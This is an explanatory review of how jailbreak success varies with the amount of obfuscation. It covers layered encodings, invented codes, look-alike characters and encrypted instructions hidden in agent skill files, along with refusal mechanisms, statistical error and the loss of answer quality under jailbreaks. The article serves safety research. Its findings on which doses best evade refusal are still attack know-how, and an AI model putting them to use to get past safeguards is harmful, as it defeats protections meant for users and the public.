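# Non-monotonic dose-response curves in jailbreak prompts, and what they show about how language models refuse

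## What a dose-response curve for a jailbreak measures

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request it would normally refuse. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large and mixed collection of documents. Developers then train it to follow instructions and, in safety training, to refuse some of them, such as requests for help with a crime. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, users got around its refusals by disguising the request, surrounding it with other text or giving the model a character to play.

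Much of the research since then has asked which of these methods work. A narrower question is how the success rate changes as someone uses more of one method, such as another layer of encoding, more examples, or a longer stretch of surrounding text. For some methods, success rises only up to a point and then falls, and the reasons for the fall bear on how refusal works.

In their early and influential paper *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) defined a jailbreak attack as a modified version of a forbidden request, submitted in the hope of getting an on-topic answer to the original. They sorted the replies by hand into refusals, on-topic answers and "unclear" replies, in which the model had not understood the modified prompt or had answered something else. They did not grade the on-topic answers for accuracy. The unclear replies matter for any curve that falls, because a model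 can stop giving harmful answers without refusing anything.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's traditional method as training models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, and calls it brittle when a prompt obscures the user's intent. Starting with GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models to be as helpful as they can within safety limits, so a reply can now be neither a refusal nor harmful. Anthropic also runs classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and block any that do not look clearly safe. A blocked request is therefore not always evidence about how the model itself refuses.

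The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a stated scoring rule. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats this number as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial estimates survival among patients at large. Which probability it estimates depends on the pool of requests, the conditions of the attack and the definition of success. A judge, either a person or a program, applies that definition, and judges can disagree widely. Comparing two rates makes sense only if all of these match, so everything except the dose should stay fixed along a dose-response curve.

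That includes the number of tries. Many studies count a request as a success if any of several tries succeeds. If each try works independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of p = 0.01, where 90 tries raise the chance from 1% to about 60%. If the number of tries grew with the dose, the curve would climb even for an ingredient that had no effect.

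### Dose and response

The vocabulary comes from toxicology, where a dose-response curve plots the size of an effect against the amount of a substance. Toxicologists have long worked from the maxim "the dose makes the poison", which goes back to the sixteenth-century physician Paracelsus. *A Clash of Old and New Scientific Concepts in Toxicity* points out that the maxim holds only for monotonic curves, whose slope may vary but never changes sign. If the curve changes direction, tests at high doses can miss effects at lower ones. Similarly, a developer who tests a model only against the heaviest disguise and sees few harmful answers may wrongly conclude that lighter disguises are safer still.

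In a jailbreak experiment, the dose is the measured amount of one ingredient, such as layers of encoding, number of examples or tokens of context (a token is a word or a piece of one). The response is the attack success rate. Unlike milligrams of a chemical, these units may not be equal, since a second layer of encoding may add far more difficulty than the first. The horizontal axis therefore often only ranks the doses. If the order is right, the curve still shows whether there is a peak, because stretching or squeezing the axis moves a peak without creating or removing one.

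A rising monotonic curve never drops as the dose grows. It is saturating if it eventually levels off, as it must when the success rate approaches 100%. An inverted U rises to a peak at an intermediate dose, then falls. Multi-phase curves change direction more than once. *Studying endocrine disrupting chemicals from molecular targets to mixture model approach*, a review of chemicals that interfere with hormones, includes them among the non-monotonic shapes that toxicologists meet. Non-monotonic curves can arise when two or more monotonic effects add together. *Opinion on the impact of non‐monotonic dose responses* (More, Benford and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Food Safety Authority, mentions this explanation, which carries over well to jailbreaks.

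In an early attempt to treat a jailbreak ingredient as a dose, *Subtoxic Questions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) added increasing numbers of short stock sentences to harmless questions that GPT-3.5 mistook for harmful ones. The replies moved by stages from flat refusal, through answers hedged with warnings, to full answers. From this, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built a model in which a sentence that helps once always helps more when repeated, so the model cannot produce a curve that falls at higher doses. They ran each combination five times, which is too few to detect a modest fall, and results from harmless questions don't show what happens with harmful ones.

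### Three explanations

Two of the three explanations that recur in work on these curves come from Wei and colleagues. One of them, competing objectives, is that developers train a model to do several things at once: continue text plausibly, follow instructions and stay safe. A prompt can set these against each other, so that refusing would mean breaking an instruction or producing a very improbable piece of text. Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. When they added one set of instructions about the form of the reply, GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 25% of the requests. When they reversed the meaning of those instructions, the figure dropped to zero, so the effect depended on the content of the added text. On this account, a larger dose should push the model further towards compliance, and the curve should rise and then level off. A fall would need some further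 cause.

Distribution shift, which Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalization, arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model can therefore understand some inputs that it never learned to refuse. Their main example was a request rewritten in a standard computer encoding. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses the same pair of explanations, and attributes this one to safety training that overfits to patterns in limited data. Under this explanation, a jailbreak input has to lie outside what safety training covered but within what the model can handle. Making an input steadily less like ordinary text should first move it outside safety training's coverage and eventually beyond the model's abilities, so we would expect an inverted U. However, Wei and colleagues had no access to the internals of GPT-4 or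 Claude, and acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly.

Later work examined what happens inside open models. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A direction is a pattern across that list that can be present to a greater or lesser degree. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) compared activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models and found a refusal direction in each. Erasing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Researchers can therefore measure this direction, as well as the final answer, as the dose changes.

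A single direction probably doesn't fully explain refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found whole families of directions that can control refusal, and by Zhao and colleagues, who separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing. Under some jailbreaks, the internal sign of harm persists but the refusal disappears. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) also found that, in small models, erasing the English refusal direction undid only 0% to 2% of refusals when the request used look-alike digits and symbols for letters. In one of those models, erasing the Arabic direction undid 51% of refusals in English, so a change of input alone does not explain why erasing the English direction had so little effect.

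The third explanation is attention dilution. A model uses a mechanism called attention to weigh earlier words unequally when it computes the next one, and added text may leave less weight for the harmful words. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) proposes that words that express harmful intent strengthen the signal along the refusal direction and harmless words weaken it, so a long harmless passage lowers the total. Arditi and colleagues had already seen attention shift away from a harmful request when they appended an optimised string to it, though they examined only one model and one string. If dilution is the cause, success should rise with the amount of text. Enough text might also make the model lose track of the request, which would lower success again, but the explanation does not specify at what length this would happen.

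### The simplest model of a peak

A harmful answer requires two things. The model must not refuse, and it must then understand the request and answer it well. So:

success = P(not refused) × P(understood and answered well, given not refused)

Suppose raising the dose of an ingredient makes refusal rarer but also makes the request harder to understand. The table gives invented numbers for two models at five doses. Both models refuse equally often, but the stronger one is better at understanding the requests as they become harder to follow.

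| Dose | Not refused (both models) | Answered well (weaker) | Success (weaker) | Answered well (stronger) | Success (stronger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Success rises and then falls as the dose increases, even though each of its two factors moves in only one direction. The weaker model peaks at dose 3 with 0.64, and the stronger one at dose 4 with 0.81. Success falls from one dose to the next whenever the chance of answering well shrinks by a larger proportion than the chance of escaping refusal grows. Between doses 3 and 4, the chance of escaping refusal grows by about 19%, while the chance of answering well drops by 37.5% for the weaker model and only 11% for the stronger one. Once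 95% of requests escape refusal, no further dose can raise that share by more than about a twentieth, but comprehension can still drop to nothing. Success must therefore peak at some dose if comprehension keeps getting worse.

StrongREJECT, a widely used scoring method, has the same form for each individual answer. Nguyen and colleagues describe it as giving a refusal zero and any other answer a score between 0 and 1 for how specific and convincing it is. The decomposition is true by arithmetic, but an experiment can test the claim that the two factors move in opposite directions as the dose rises.

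The encoding results from Wei and colleagues show both factors, although at only one dose. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused only 6% of the encoded requests, but 91% of its replies were unclear and 3% were on-topic answers. GPT-4 refused 66% and answered the other 34%. As a product of the two factors, success was roughly 0.94 × 0.03 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.34 × 1.00 for GPT-4. The second factor counts only whether the answer was on topic, since nobody graded its quality. GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore looks almost defenceless if one counts refusals, even though it gave very few harmful answers.

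The weakest assumption in the table is that the invented models refuse equally often and differ only in comprehension. In the same data, GPT-4 understood more and also refused far more. A model has to understand a request before it can object to its content, so both factors may depend on the same understanding, and part of the rising side may come from requests that the model could no longer recognise as harmful. This dependence is only partial, since *Recoverable but Unused* attributes jailbreaks in altered scripts to models that can recover the meaning but fail to act on it. A model trained on safe completions may also give a deliberately vague answer, which lowers the second factor without any loss of understanding. The two-factor model is a starting point for reading a curve, but separating the causes takes extra measurements, such as how often a model can reconstruct the disguised text.

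### Telling a fall from noise

A measured success rate would come out differently with another sample of requests, so a dip after a peak may be chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard calculation. For a success rate p measured on n independent requests, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and for the difference between two rates A and B it is

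SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

A 95% confidence interval is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The z-score is the difference divided by its standard error, and by convention a z-score above 1.96 or below -1.96 is treated as a sign that chance is an unlikely explanation.

With 50 requests at each dose, the weaker model's fall from 0.64 to 0.48 would not rule out a flat curve. The standard errors at the two doses would be 0.068 and 0.071, and the standard error of the difference would be 0.098. The fall of 0.16 would then have a z-score of 1.6 and a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.35. With 200 requests per dose, the z-score would be 3.3. The larger drop from 0.64 to 0.20 would be clear even with 50 requests, at a z-score of 5.0.

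Most dose-response experiments can do better than this, because they put the same requests through every dose. Some requests are easy at all doses and some are hard at all of them, and comparing each request with itself removes that shared variation. Miller's formula for the paired case is

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

where the correlation is between the outcomes at the two doses, request by request. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error in the example shrinks to 0.069 and the z-score rises to 2.3, enough to pass the conventional threshold with the same 50 requests. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) likewise recommends paired comparison as a general habit. A reader who has only the published rates must usually fall back on the unpaired formula, which tends to understate the evidence for a fall when the requests were the same.

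Other errors can make a chance fall look real. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formulas tend to give error bars that are too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred items, and jailbreak studies often have far fewer. If a study asks each of 50 requests four times, the 200 answers are not independent, so Miller averages the answers to each request first. The highest point on a noisy curve is also likely to be high partly by chance, so the next point will tend to be lower even where the true curve is flat.

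Toxicologists have run into this on a large scale. More and colleagues describe a review of published animal data that had shown signs of non-monotonic responses, all from studies with at least five dose groups. The reviewers applied six checks to each data set, including whether the turn could be explained by random variation around a flat or monotonic curve, or by a single outlying dose group. Of the 179 data sets they analysed, 10 passed all six checks. In most of the others, a single outlying dose group had probably produced the apparent turn.

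## Obfuscation: success rises, peaks and falls as decoding gets harder

Obfuscation hides the wording of a request but leaves enough information to work out its meaning, as with ciphers, computer encodings and look-alike characters. Of the ingredients that researchers have measured, it has the clearest inverted U. In *Three Minds, One Legend*, Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied one to six encodings in succession to requests and sent the results to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025. They tested the model both answering at once and writing out its reasoning first. Another language model scored the answers for harm and relevance, and people then checked every answer it flagged as unsafe.

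With and without reasoning, the jailbreak success rate rose with the number of layers, peaked and then fell. The peak came at two layers without reasoning and at three with it, and was higher with reasoning, at just over 65%. Reasoning raised the success rate whenever there were two or more layers, but at one layer it seems to have helped the model refuse.

### What recovery explains

Nguyen and colleagues also measured the recovery rate, the share of obfuscated requests whose original meaning the model reconstructs. Their figures for the first three doses are:

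| Layers | Recovery rate | Attack success rate | Success per recovered request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 1.6% | 2% |
| 2 | 99.4% | 53.6% | 54% |
| 3 | 91.6% | 65.6% | 72% |

The last column divides success by recovery, on the assumption that the model can give a harmful answer only to a request it has recovered. Recovery barely changes over these doses, so it can't explain the rise in success. At one layer, the model could recover almost every request but gave almost no harmful answers. At three layers, it gave harmful answers to most of the requests it recovered. Success therefore seems to rise because the model refuses less often.

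Success seems to fall because the model understands fewer of the requests. Recovery drops noticeably from four layers onwards, and at six layers Claude 3.7 Sonnet could recover only about half of the requests. On the same assumption, success at six layers can't be much above 50%, and would be about 36% if the model still gave harmful answers to 72% of the requests it recovered. Both figures are well below the peak, as the two-factor model predicts.

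The main test set had 125 requests, and the success rates in the table are all multiples of 1/125. With that many requests, the rise from 1.6% to 53.6% is too large to be chance. A fall from 65.6% to 50% would have a z-score of 2.5, which is also past the usual threshold. The step from two layers to three is less certain, with a z-score of 1.95 by the unpaired formula. The evidence that success peaks is therefore stronger than the evidence for exactly where it peaks.

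The 125 requests came from a pool that had already failed with one layer of encoding. Nguyen and colleagues tried nine encodings, one at a time, on 1,583 harmful requests to OpenAI's o4-mini, then drew the test set from the 296 requests that never succeeded. This makes the start of the curve unusually low, especially for o4-mini. Across all 1,583 requests, each single encoding succeeded 15% to 27% of the time. A random sample would probably show a smaller rise, but the selection gives no reason to expect a fall after three layers.

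A second version of the experiment adjusted the choice of encodings after each failure, and its success rate kept rising, to 85.6% at six layers. This doesn't contradict the inverted U, because this version recorded the smallest number of layers that worked for each request. A request that succeeded at one number of layers therefore also counts as a success at every higher number, so the curve can't fall.

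### The peak moves with decoding ability

If success falls at high doses because models stop understanding the prompt, a model that decodes better should peak at a higher dose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's peak shifts from two layers to three when it reasons, which is one sign of this, but a comparison between models gives stronger evidence. *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (Handa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on 50 harmful requests, first with one encoding that all four could read fairly well, then with a second encoding added in twelve different ways. The table includes a baseline with no encoding, and for two layers it gives each model's best result of the twelve.

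| Model | Success, no encoding | Success, one layer | Success, two layers | Recovery, one layer | Recovery, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40% | 78% | 98% | 92% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8% | 66% | 32% | 92% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 54% | 46% | 82% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 88% | 46% | 90% | 0% |

The second layer raised success only on GPT-4o, the one model that could still decode the result. The other three peaked at one layer. Even with only 50 requests, the drops at two layers for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B are too large to be chance, but the drop for Llama 3.1 70B could be. Taking the best of twelve results favours the two-layer scores, so the drops are, if anything, understated.

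The same choice exaggerates the rise on GPT-4o. Averaged over all twelve combinations, attack success was 45% with two layers, barely above the 40% with one. In six combinations, GPT-4o recovered at least half of the requests, and success ranged from 60% to 78%. In the other six, it recovered 26% or fewer, and success ranged from 8% to 42%. So two layers can be a moderate or a very heavy dose, depending on which two are combined.

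These results also show that recovery is not a strict ceiling on success. Llama 3.1 8B recovered none of the requests in its best two-layer condition, yet the judge counted 46% of its answers as harmful. Handa and colleagues found that models often decode part of a sentence and guess the rest, which would partly explain the gap. They also added a sentence to each request to steer the model towards a harmful answer, and that sentence may have given away part of the subject. The 50% limit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at six layers is therefore only approximate.

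A finer scale of difficulty gives a similar curve. In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) taught models an invented code within the prompt and varied how many letters of the alphabet it replaced, from none to all 26. Intermediate settings worked best on Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Failed attacks usually produced a refusal, jumbled text or a short, useless reply. Huang and colleagues treat the last two as signs of poor performance rather than safety. The sweep used only 35 requests, so a single request changes the success rate at a given setting by almost three percentage points. Each request had six tries at every setting, which raises the whole curve but doesn't favour one setting over another.

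Huang and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are most vulnerable to harder codes. Their results support this within the Claude family, where the most effective code for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was harder than the one for Claude 3 Haiku. However, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini were most vulnerable at the same difficulty.

If a model rarely refuses plain requests, obfuscating them should not raise the success rate. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, repeated the letter-replacement test on 100 requests with three open models, including Mistral-7B. The highest success rate on Mistral-7B, 81%, came when the code replaced no letters, which amounts to asking in plain text. Once the code replaced some letters, success never exceeded 28%, and in most conditions where it replaced at least half the alphabet, success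 was 2% or lower. The paper presents the 81% as the attack's best result on this model, although that setting involved no obfuscation. On Mistral-7B, obfuscation mainly prevented answers that the model would have given to a plain request.

### Decoding can also bring refusal back

A model that decodes a request can answer it, but it can also recognise it as harmful. In single-layer tests on o4-mini by Nguyen and colleagues, the model recovered over 97% of the requests in eight of the nine encodings, but only 16% to 27% of attempts succeeded, perhaps because it often recognised the requests as harmful. With the ninth encoding, it recovered only 45% of the requests, and 15% of attempts succeeded. If all those successes came from recovered requests, the attack succeeded on 34% of the requests the model recovered, a higher share than for any of the easier encodings. Harder decoding meant that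 the model recovered far fewer requests, but it may also have weakened refusal of those it did recover.

*Recoverable but Unused* tested whether models refuse more often when they decode a request before answering it. Five open models received harmful requests in altered scripts, such as Arabic written in Latin letters. Each model either answered straight away or first rewrote the request in its normal script and then answered the rewritten version. Rewriting first raised the refusal rate in 11 of 15 combinations of model and script. The largest gain was for Gemma-3-4B, which went from refusing 34% of requests to 86%, compared with 100% when the requests were in ordinary Hindi script. Models tended to regain more of the lost refusals when their rewriting matched the original more closely, with a correlation of 0.62. Each combination had only 50 requests, but the direction of the effect is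 fairly consistent.

Larger models differ more in how they respond. Sun, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Semantic Cloaking for Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models*, hid key terms in 100 harmful requests and normally kept the models from writing out the decoded text. When they asked for the full decoding instead, success fell from 86% to 51% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 94% to 79% on Llama 3.3 70B. It hardly changed on most of the other nine models, and on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B it rose from 82% to 97%. Writing out the harmful words evidently makes some models more likely to refuse, but many still comply.

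Sun and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the disguises. With only the easiest ones, success on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 10%. It rose to 80% when they included harder single disguises and to 86% when they added combinations of two. Success on most models changed little between the last two conditions, so the curve levels off without a clear fall. The easiest condition offered less variety, which may explain part of its low score. These disguises may all have been too easy to make success fall, since they affected only some of the words.

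### Recovery and compliance in agents

*Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits* (Chen, Chen and Yu, October 2026) measures decoding separately from what a model does afterwards. It tests eight agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools and can load "skills", files of instructions written by other people. Chen, Chen and Yu hid an encoded instruction in these files and counted how often the agents recovered it and how often they then successfully carried it out. This is a prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source is made to look like a legitimate instruction, while the user's own request is innocent. An agent that declines may do so as much because of the instruction's source as because of its content, so the results apply only partly to jailbreaks.

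Chen and colleagues used 139 cases and two doses, a simple cipher alone and the same cipher with a layer of encryption added. Overall success is the product of two measured rates:

success = recovery × success given recovery

The table shows each rate with the cipher alone and then with the extra layer.

| Model | Recovery | Success given recovery | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | 25.9% → 94.2% | 44.4% → 31.3% | 11.5% → 29.5% |
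| Gemma-4-31B | 53.2% → 71.2% | 59.5% → 56.6% | 31.7% → 40.3% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 15.1% → 61.9% | 33.3% → 10.5% | 5.0% → 6.5% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 84.2% → 93.5% | 56.4% → 38.5% | 47.5% → 36.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 46.8% → 26.6% | 44.6% → 27.0% | 20.9% → 7.2% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5.5 | 60.4% → 36.0% | 33.3% → 6.0% | 20.1% → 2.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.4% → 38.8% | 7.3% → 11.1% | 5.8% → 4.3% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 55.4% → 0% | 2.6% → undefined | 1.4% → 0% |

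The extra layer raised overall success for three models and lowered it for five. GPT-6-Sol had the largest rise, even though the share of recovered instructions it acted on fell from 44.4% (16 of 36) to 31.3% (41 of 131). Had that share stayed at 44.4%, overall success would have reached about 42%. The fall may be due to chance (z = −1.4), but there is stronger evidence of a fall for Claude-Sonnet-5.5 (z = −4.4) and Muse-Glimmer-30B (z = −2.9).

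Four of the eight models recovered the instruction more often with the extra layer than without it. The layered version came with a script that did the final decryption. GPT-6-Sol also tried to decode something in 97.8% of the layered cases, compared with 33.1% of the others. The extra layer is therefore a poor dose in the strict sense, because it changed the tools available and how often the agent tried, as well as the difficulty.

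Refusal can also lower the recovery rate itself. In some runs Qwen3.8-27B decoded the first layer, identified the result as an injection and stopped, and Chen and colleagues counted these runs as failures to recover the full instruction. The drop in recovery from 78.4% to 38.8% with a second layer was therefore partly due to the model recognising the injection, not just to the difficulty of decoding. Refusals could be mistaken for decoding failures in the same way on the falling side of any obfuscation curve, if a model works through several layers and stops when harmful words begin to appear.

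### Wording or meaning?

For requests in plain text, refusal depends mainly on meaning, though wording also has some effect. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compared harmful and harmless requests with and without alarming words. In one test, the model refused every harmful request, with or without the alarming words. It refused 59% of harmless requests that contained such words and 8% of those that didn't. In a second test, where refusal was not already at 100%, removing the alarming words lowered refusal of harmful requests from 66% to 59%.

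Models can refuse obfuscated requests purely because of how the text looks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, sent 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes to four open models, first in plain text and then in look-alike characters. In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. In look-alike characters, it refused 99% of both, while Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the harmful requests and only 30% of the harmless ones. In a test with only harmful requests, the two models would look about equally safe.

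For Llama, most of the change came from the text around the request, which announced an encoding and asked the model to work with it. The model refused 83% of harmless requests when that text was present but nothing was encoded. Mistral-7B could not read a second alphabet, and it refused every request written in it, harmless or not. So a model can refuse an input it doesn't understand, and some of the fall in an obfuscation curve could come from prompts that look more and more suspicious. Including harmless requests at each dose would show whether this happens, but the graded experiments on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini reported no refusal rates for harmless requests.

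Refusal seems to respond to both wording and meaning, at different moments. A model can refuse as soon as it reads a prompt that resembles something safety training covered. It can also refuse later, once it has written out the decoded request or received it from a tool. An intermediate dose may work because it avoids the early refusal and the later one is unreliable. This account fits the results, but nobody has yet tracked refusal inside a model as the number of obfuscation layers increases.

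### Distribution shift or failure to comprehend

Distribution shift, the idea that safety training doesn't cover every input a model can understand, predicts that a model will stop refusing while it can still understand the request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results at two and three layers fit this prediction, as do GPT-4o's on the combinations it could decode. At their best doses, both models decoded more than 90% of the requests and answered most of them.

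Smaller models can refuse less often without giving more harmful answers. In *Recoverable but Unused*, ten open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters refused an average of 93% of harmful requests in Arabic script and 25% of the same requests in Latin letters. On-topic answers did not increase with the change to Latin letters, going from 5.6% to 5.0%. Most of the missing refusals were replaced by off-topic text, which made up 64% of replies to the Latin-letter requests. A separate judge found specific, usable harmful content in at most 4.5% of replies for any model in any altered script.

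These models often failed to refuse requests whose meaning they could identify in a separate test. Qwen3-4B chose the correct meaning of a rewritten request from four similar options 78.5% of the time, but refused only 5% of the same kind of request when answering freely. Models refused only 18% of the individual requests they had identified, compared with 8% of those they could not identify. Recovery measured in a separate test can therefore overstate how much a model understands while it is answering.

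Failure to understand the question doesn't explain most failed attacks on larger models either. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) labelled replies from eight models by hand in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, noting whether the model had understood the disguised question. Single-prompt attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time overall and 28.7% of the time when the model had understood, so about seven in ten still failed despite the model understanding.

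Distribution shift better explains the rise in attack success in models that decode well, and loss of comprehension better explains the fall. In weaker models, comprehension may fail at the same dose as refusal. In that case, refusals disappear but few harmful answers replace them.

### Newer models

The clearest curves come from models that are now well over a year old, and evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested families of attacks on seven models, some of them small and open, and found obfuscation among the most consistently effective. Four of the models gave no harmful answers to direct requests, but all seven gave some when the requests were obfuscated. *Poisoned Skills* (2026), which also tested seven models, added obfuscation to an attack that already worked 44.8% of the time. One obfuscation method left the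 average success rate almost unchanged at 43.4%, and another cut it to 30.1%. Obfuscation may add little when another part of the attack has already weakened refusal, and it can still make the text harder to follow.

Some recent Anthropic models resist fixed forms of obfuscation almost completely. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports roughly 50,000 attempts on each model, with 80 confirmed successes on Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 on Fable 5 (0.04%). These rates are per attempt, and each request was tried in several disguises, so they aren't directly comparable with the per-request rates on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They are also far too low to reveal a peak unless the attempts are sorted by difficulty. The closest to a graded test on models from late 2026 is Chen and colleagues' work on encoded instructions, but it used only two doses, so it can show a rise or a fall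 but not an inverted U.

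## Answer quality: what complex jailbreaks cost, and why stronger models lose less

A model can decode a disguised request, agree to answer it and still get the answer wrong. Early jailbreak researchers often missed this because they counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 for an attack that only translated requests into another language. Most of the replies they got were empty or incoherent.

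"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" tests the hypothesis that jailbreaks themselves make models less capable. A poor answer from a safety-trained model could also reflect partial refusal, so the paper uses two tests in which refusal should not be a factor. It applies 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests on Dolphin, an open model retrained to remove its safety training, and to 171 harmless exam questions on GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusal in safety-trained models tended to produce the worst answers. These results compare different attacks rather than different doses of one attack, so they don't form a dose-response curve. The same trade-off within a single attack would produce a peak.

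### Measuring the loss

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name and defined it as the share of a model's normal accuracy that disappears under a jailbreak:

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its score fell to 32.3% under one complex attack and 49% under another. The tax, or share of accuracy lost, was therefore (74.2 − 32.3) / 74.2 = 56% for the first attack and 34% for the second.

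These figures understate the damage because each question has four options, so guessing alone would score about 25%. Even a model that had lost all its ability would show a tax of only 66%. The more damaging attack removed 85% of Claude Opus 4's advantage over guessing, and the other removed 51%.

How much a tax lowers the attack success rate depends on how good an answer has to be to count as harmful. In their tests of safeguards, Cunningham and colleagues required an answer to meet at least half as many grading criteria as one from an unguarded model. With such a threshold, a moderate tax may not change the success rate, while a slightly larger one turns many successes into failures. A curve could then stay flat over several doses and drop suddenly, even if answer quality declined steadily.

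### Models trained to refuse harmless questions

The jailbreak tax is hard to measure directly on harmful requests because few of them have answers that a researcher can easily check. Nikolić and colleagues instead used biology and mathematics questions, which have checkable answers. Models don't normally refuse such questions, so the researchers gave some Llama 3.1 models a standing instruction not to answer them and trained others on examples of refusals. With either method, the 70-billion-parameter model refused more than 95% of school mathematics problems.

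For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers relied on the model's existing safety training and reworded mathematics problems to involve bombs or drugs. Because the rewording might have made the problems harder, they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form. They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and compared each model's accuracy under jailbreak with its accuracy on questions it was willing to answer. They calculated jailbroken accuracy only from replies that attempted an answer, so refusals did not count as lost accuracy.

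The loss of accuracy, or jailbreak tax, ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Retraining a model to answer again reduced its accuracy very little, as did filling the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions. The largest losses came from attacks in which a second language model repeatedly rewrote the prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26% of its accuracy, although two of the rewriting attacks got it to answer more than 99% of the time.

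Unlike Souly and colleagues, Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often an attack overcame refusal and how much it reduced accuracy. Getting past refusal therefore doesn't in itself seem to make answers worse. The damage depends on how an attack changes the prompt. If an ingredient leaves the question easy to read, adding more of it may never make the dose-response curve fall through lost accuracy.

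### The loss shrinks across Claude models

*Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that attacks using ciphers and less common languages often got past refusal but scored poorly on answer quality, and suggests that they could become a greater threat once models handle such text better. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) tested how the jailbreak tax varies with model capability by applying 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models. Nineteen used ciphers, and the rest used other methods such as role-play. Most of the 28 came from experienced testers who had been attacking Anthropic's safeguards, not from academic papers.

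The models answered harmless multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks, mostly on biology. WMDP Bio mainly tests factual knowledge, ProtocolQA covers laboratory procedures, and VCT covers practical virology. CloningScenarios contains multi-step problems about DNA cloning, and GPQA Diamond is the set from the Claude Opus 4 example. For each jailbreak and for the baseline, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best overall score.

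The table gives the tax for each model, calculated from the published accuracies and averaged over the jailbreaks.

| Model | WMDP Bio | ProtocolQA | VCT | CloningScenarios | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 30% | 32% | 31% | 39% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 14% | 18% | 34% | 30% | 27% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 11% | 21% | 27% | 24% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 7% | 6% | 11% | 17% | 18% | 11.8% |
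| Opus 4.6 | 6% | 4% | 12% | 17% | 17% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 2% | 0% | 6% | 25% | 6% | 7.7% |

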